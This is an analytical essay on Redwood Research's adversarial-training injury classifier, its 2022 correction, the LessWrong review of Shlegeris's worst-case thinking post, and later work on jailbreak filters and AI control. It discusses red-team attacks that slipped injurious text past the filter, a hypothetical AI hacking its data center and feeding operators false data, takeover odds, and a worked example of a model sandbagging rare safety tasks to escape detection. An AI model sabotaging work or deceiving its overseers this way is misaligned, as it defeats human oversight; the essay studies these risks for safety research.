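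Under Redwood Research's post about the example, a commenter reported that GPT-3 recognized the injury when told to work through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had built the attack against a different model. He said the important question was how easily someone could find failures in GPT-3 by attacking it with the same tools. The commenter answered that GPT-3 also got the example wrong when asked directly, so reasoning through the text did seem to help. Neither had tested a classifier that reasoned this way against an attack designed for it.

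### The September correction

On 17 September 2022, Redwood Research wrote that its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It added a notice to the original post. Redwood said it had fallen well short of its aim and that the project, though useful as a learning experience, had produced much less alignment progress than it had hoped.

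In a follow-up check, Redwood found that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. With the threshold at 50 percent instead of 0.2 percent, it accepted more than 99 percent of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites. Redwood compared this with the training rewrites, 79 percent of which it said labelers had marked as injurious. The figures in the paper are lower, at 62 percent for the training rewrites and 67 percent for the held-out ones. Redwood did not explain the difference. It may come from snippets labeled "Unsure", which the team treated as injurious in training.

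The conclusion holds with the lower figures. If 67 percent of the 1,513 held-out rewrites were injurious, about 1,014 contained injuries. The classifier scored at most 15 of the rewrites above 50 percent, so it missed at least 98 percent of the injurious ones at that threshold. It caught most of them at the strict threshold. Training had apparently raised their scores enough for a very cautious filter to reject them, but almost never above 50 percent. Redwood attributed this to its models being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

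Redwood also blamed its choice of examples. It had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a woman who has just slit someone's throat says that a companion made it look easy yesterday, which only hints at an earlier victim. Redwood thought it should have rewarded contractors for the most blatant injuries they could get past the classifier. It had hardly trained the classifier on failures like the exploding eyes, so it was not surprised that they remained.

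The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. Redwood suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot signs of these attacks, without getting better at detecting injuries in general. This would explain why attacks took longer while the failure rate on random stories hardly changed. More frequent updates might have forced contractors to find new tricks, and eventually to write examples that looked like ordinary stories. Redwood expected this problem to persist up to transformative AI, since a model that can recognize weak attacks may learn to defend against only those.

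### Catastrophes that require competence

Redwood's last criticism was of the task itself and resembled the difference Christiano had conceded in 2021. The classifier failed because it lacked ability, and using a larger model to reduce its mistakes would have taught the team little about alignment. By contrast, an AI that hacks its own data center and feeds the operators false data has to carry out a long series of difficult steps correctly, and it could avoid the catastrophe by not taking them.

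Redwood therefore proposed studying "competent catastrophes", failures that a model can cause only because it is capable. For the injury task, it suggested counting only injuries that the new sentence vividly describes, and training the generator itself to avoid them. The team had planned to train such a generator in 2021 but never did. A very weak model would almost never describe an injury vividly. A model that did so other than by chance would have to know something about how such descriptions work, so it should be able to learn to avoid them.

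Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had trained the classifier on a broad definition of injury and tested it on a stricter one, which would have left a safety margin. The team used the broad definition for both, so the classifier had no margin and the test included cases on which people could reasonably disagree.

Even so, Ziegler doubted that a narrow definition would be enough, because a model can write about an injury without acting coherently or deliberately. The proposal would remove many of the unintentional mistakes, and adding a trained generator gets closer to the problem Redwood cared about, but a model can describe a stabbing very well without planning to deceive the people training it.

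Redwood did not consider the project a proper negative result for adversarial training, because its own choices could explain the outcome. It had used small models, borderline examples and few updates, so a better-run project might have done much better. It concluded only that nobody should expect robustness in a difficult setting while making lots of mistakes. That is reasonable, but it means the project provided little evidence about its main question. The outcome fits Steinhardt's prediction, but we can't tell from it whether the techniques or Redwood's use of them were to blame.

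When a commenter asked why Redwood didn't fix these problems and continue, Ziegler replied that the changes would basically mean starting over. The team had moved to simpler tasks on which a computer could check for failures, because the team thought it could learn faster there. It wanted to find out whether training on weak attacks protects a model against stronger ones, how often a model needs updating, and whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

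## The 2021 Review and how the worst-case framing has held up

Shlegeris published his post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk. Each year its members review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, published in February 2023, 238 people voted, and the worst-case post finished 48th of the 149 posts that had at least one review. Shlegeris's September 2021 post about the injury filter finished 85th. The results came out more than four months after Redwood admitted that the filter had fallen well short of its aim.

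*Prizes for the 2021 Review* lists a $100 award to Shlegeris, the amount for an honorable mention. The award was almost certainly for the worst-case post, because the posts ranked just above and below it each earned an honorable mention and no post ranked below 70th did. LessWrong also tagged the post "Best of LessWrong".

Two people reviewed the post, and they disagreed. Alex Flint, an independent alignment researcher, found it "relatively banal" and thought it read like a disconnected list. He complained that Shlegeris mentioned an important idea, Yudkowsky's logistic success curve, without explaining it, and tacked on the planning fallacy at the end. He also thought the part about how the arguments differ gave only things to say when challenged, not deep differences. Overall, he felt the post "under-delivered on an important topic". The other reviewer hadn't realized they were muddled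 about worst-case thinking until they read the post, and said it gave them a good framework for the subject. They also liked the comments.

Flint was right about the planning fallacy and the logistic curve, which Shlegeris covered only briefly. His complaint about the replies is less convincing. Someone who fears a hostile search has to defend a claim about what the search selects for, while someone who works on unlikely scenarios because effort counts most there doesn't have to claim they are likely. The replies differ because different evidence would change each person's mind. But Shlegeris didn't explain this, and Phuong's two questions make it clearer than his list does.

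Neither reviewer mentioned the injury filter, though its results offer an unusually direct check on the post's main distinction.

### Rare failures can be easy to find

Shlegeris had warned against confusing how common bad outcomes are with whether an opponent can find one. Redwood measured both on the same classifiers and found that adversarial training doubled the time an attack took without measurably changing the failure rate on random stories. A developer could not have inferred either result from the other.

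The final filter had an estimated failure rate of one injury in 50,000 sentences. Someone reading its output at ten seconds a sentence would need about 139 hours, on average, to find an injury. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to write one that the classifier accepted, about 320 times faster.

Skillful searching explains only part of this gap. The attackers could also write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, so they had far more failures to choose from. Some also had software that helped them lower the filter's score one word at a time. In a January 2026 Redwood Research podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris pointed out that real attackers don't get such software. But it can't explain most of the gap, since contractors without it took only 44 minutes.

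### What Redwood stood to gain from assuming the worst

The generator that Redwood filtered produced injuries by chance, because it had learned to write fan fiction and some fan fiction is violent. If Redwood had only wanted a safe story generator, the failure rate on ordinary stories would have been the right thing to measure, and one failure in 50,000 would probably have been fine. Redwood added an adversary by having contractors play the part of a future AI that might deliberately evade its filter.

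So Redwood wasn't facing a hostile search in 2021. It was assuming one, much as the cryptographers assumed a constant eavesdropper.

Choosing a very hard problem is a worse choice if the most likely outcome is a failure that nobody can interpret. The cryptographers would have learned something useful from either finding a method or discovering that none existed, but Redwood got neither result. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the Redwood team wrote that a success would have been, as far as it knew, the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. The team could then have removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. Instead, the project failed, and it had too many mistakes for the failure to establish that the problem was unsolvable.

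The theoretical work went no better. Greenblatt, who joined around December 2021, spent his early months at Redwood on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, without using any machine-learning models. He said this was reasonable at the time but "didn't go anywhere". Shlegeris remembered hoping that the theorists at the Alignment Research Center might, within a few months, make enough progress to give Redwood a good solution to alignment as it then understood the problem, but they didn't.

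One pessimistic assumption behind that theory, that researchers would have no interpretability tools, does look more plausible now. Redwood spent much of 2022 on interpretability and came away discouraged. It developed a way to score how well an explanation accounts for what a neural network does, tried it on explanations other researchers had published, and found the scores unimpressive. Greenblatt tried to work out how very small language models decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He found many small rules of thumb, some adding to a prediction and others subtracting from it, and no simple way to write them all down.

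Greenblatt cautioned that the results came from small models and might not fully carry over to large ones. Other researchers were more hopeful than he was. But Redwood's experience is a decent argument for having some plans that don't depend on understanding a model's internals.

### Was the problem impossible?

Steinhardt had predicted that full robustness was not achievable, and that defending against even a fairly restricted adversary would lower accuracy on ordinary data too much.

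The final classifier shows the conflict between robustness and accuracy. It caught most of the held-out attacks only at a threshold so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. A story generator can write another sentence when one is rejected, but an email filter that threw away a quarter of legitimate mail would be unacceptable.

Whether the failure supports the stronger claim, that the task was impossible, depends on how likely the project was to succeed if the task was possible. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 50 percent chance it was impossible. If a well-run project would succeed 80 percent of the time when success is possible, its failure should raise that figure to

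0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83 percent.

If a first attempt with small models and few updates would succeed only 20 percent of the time, failure should raise it to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 percent.

These numbers are invented, but judging by Redwood's own list of mistakes, the project was much closer to the second case. Steinhardt may well have been right, though the project was a weak test of his prediction.

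### Optimism about the project itself

The project is a good example of the planning fallacy, which the post mentions in one sentence. In the podcast, Shlegeris said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had not been very influential. He wished the team had assumed from the start that its first machine-learning paper of this kind would go badly. It could then have spent one month on a first project, produced something tangible, learned from the whole process, and moved on with little time lost. Instead, Redwood's entire technical staff, about six people at first and then more, worked on the project for six months, and four people continued after that.

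In late 2021, around the time Shlegeris wrote the post, Redwood decided the project had gone pretty well. It split its research in two, with one group continuing adversarial training and another starting on interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks this judgment was "perhaps a little premature".

Redwood was therefore very pessimistic about its imagined opponent but fairly optimistic about its own work. The exercise Shlegeris recommended in the post, imagining that a plan has failed and asking why, might have helped. Some of the causes Redwood identified in September 2022 were hard to foresee, but others, such as contractors finding one trick and reusing it, seem like ones a team could have guessed.

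Shlegeris also explained why Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. He said the organization felt a lot of pressure to look strong and competent, partly because it was competing for staff with Anthropic, then a new AI company. He called this a mistake he regretted, and he now thinks Redwood should have insisted on accuracy throughout and hired the people who were attracted by that. Several people had criticized the announcement, and he found Karnofsky's criticism the most helpful.

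In a later review of Redwood's correction, a LessWrong reader called the filter a reasonable project and said they were very glad Redwood had admitted overstating its results. The reader had the impression that Redwood had changed its ways and had made no similar errors since.

Redwood also changed how it chooses projects. Shlegeris said that in 2021 he was already giving talks about how to improve existing alignment plans at the margin, but didn't pick his research that way. He said Redwood now looks for work that is fairly easy and might not otherwise get done. This is close to Steinhardt's advice in the comments to work on neglected problems that look solvable. Greenblatt wondered whether Redwood had overcorrected and now made too few ambitious bets.

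### Success is not all or nothing

The logistic argument in the post assumes that things either go well or don't. Greenblatt's estimate in the podcast of about a 35 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI is a useful test of it. At 35 percent, the logistic curve's slope, p(1 − p), is about 0.23, or 91 percent of its maximum, so effort does nearly as much good in a world that matches his estimate as in one with even odds. For someone with his views, the argument gives almost no reason to concentrate on worlds that are worse than expected.

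A bigger problem is that Greenblatt expects the successes to vary enormously in value. He guessed that if humans stayed in control, remained sane, and lived in a world about as democratic as present-day France, the future would still achieve only 10 or 20 percent of its possible value, mostly because people wouldn't think carefully about how to use their resources.

To show what this implies, he compared two worlds. In one, the chance of AI takeover is 5 percent and a future without takeover achieves 10 percent of its potential. In the other, the chance of takeover is 80 percent but a future without it achieves 50 percent. If a takeover is worth nothing, the expected values are

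0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10,

so the far more dangerous world comes out slightly ahead. Greenblatt wasn't recommending the trade, which he called a terrible one to be making. He was pointing out that improving the good outcomes can matter as much as preventing the bad ones.

In 2021, a commenter had made the corresponding point about failures, arguing that some would be much worse than others. Both points weaken the post's rule that effort should go where the odds are even, but they don't necessarily change what people should work on, because some things are much easier to influence than others. After accounting for this, Greenblatt still thought most people should work on preventing AI takeover.

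### Opponents that nobody had to hire

Redwood had to pay people to attack its filter. Since then, many people have tried to trick chatbots into giving forbidden answers, which is known as jailbreaking. Shlegeris had allowed for such opponents in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, where he noted that the danger sometimes comes from other people or other AIs rather than from the model in training.

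In 2025, Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, which are filters designed to stop jailbreaks. Shlegeris thought Redwood's project had been very similar in some ways, and that it differed mainly in using a "dumb and fake" definition of failure instead of a real one. But when he asked the researcher Ethan Perez whether Redwood's paper had helped with the classifiers, Perez said it hadn't had much influence. Greenblatt thought Redwood plausibly should have built similar classifiers itself in 2022 or 2023.

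Greenblatt's impression was that Anthropic relied more on attacks written by AI and never needed tools as elaborate as Redwood's, because simpler methods were already working well. If so, a filter can be useful against real attackers without being unbeatable. Steinhardt was talking about the techniques of 2021, and Anthropic had much more capable models to work with, so this doesn't refute him. But it suggests that Redwood's insistence on "never" made the problem harder than some practical purposes required.

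Stopping a person from misusing a model is still a different problem from stopping a model that has its own reasons to misbehave. Redwood later turned to the second problem and worked on safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to defeat them.

A model that is trying to defeat its safeguards could be hard to catch by measuring its average performance. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can complete half of its tasks but deliberately completes only 40 percent of those in safety research. By a standard statistical formula, a test needs about 385 independent safety research tasks and as many other tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

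If the model instead sabotaged only one safety task in a thousand and did its best on the rest, its average would fall from 50 to 49.95 percent, and the same test would need about 16 million tasks in each group. A model that held back only when it mattered most would be very hard to catch this way, which is the old argument for assuming an opponent and searching directly for the model's failures.

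One answer Shlegeris allowed to someone who fears a hostile search was that the adversary isn't good enough to find the harmful actions. This answer is good for a weak model but becomes less convincing as models improve.
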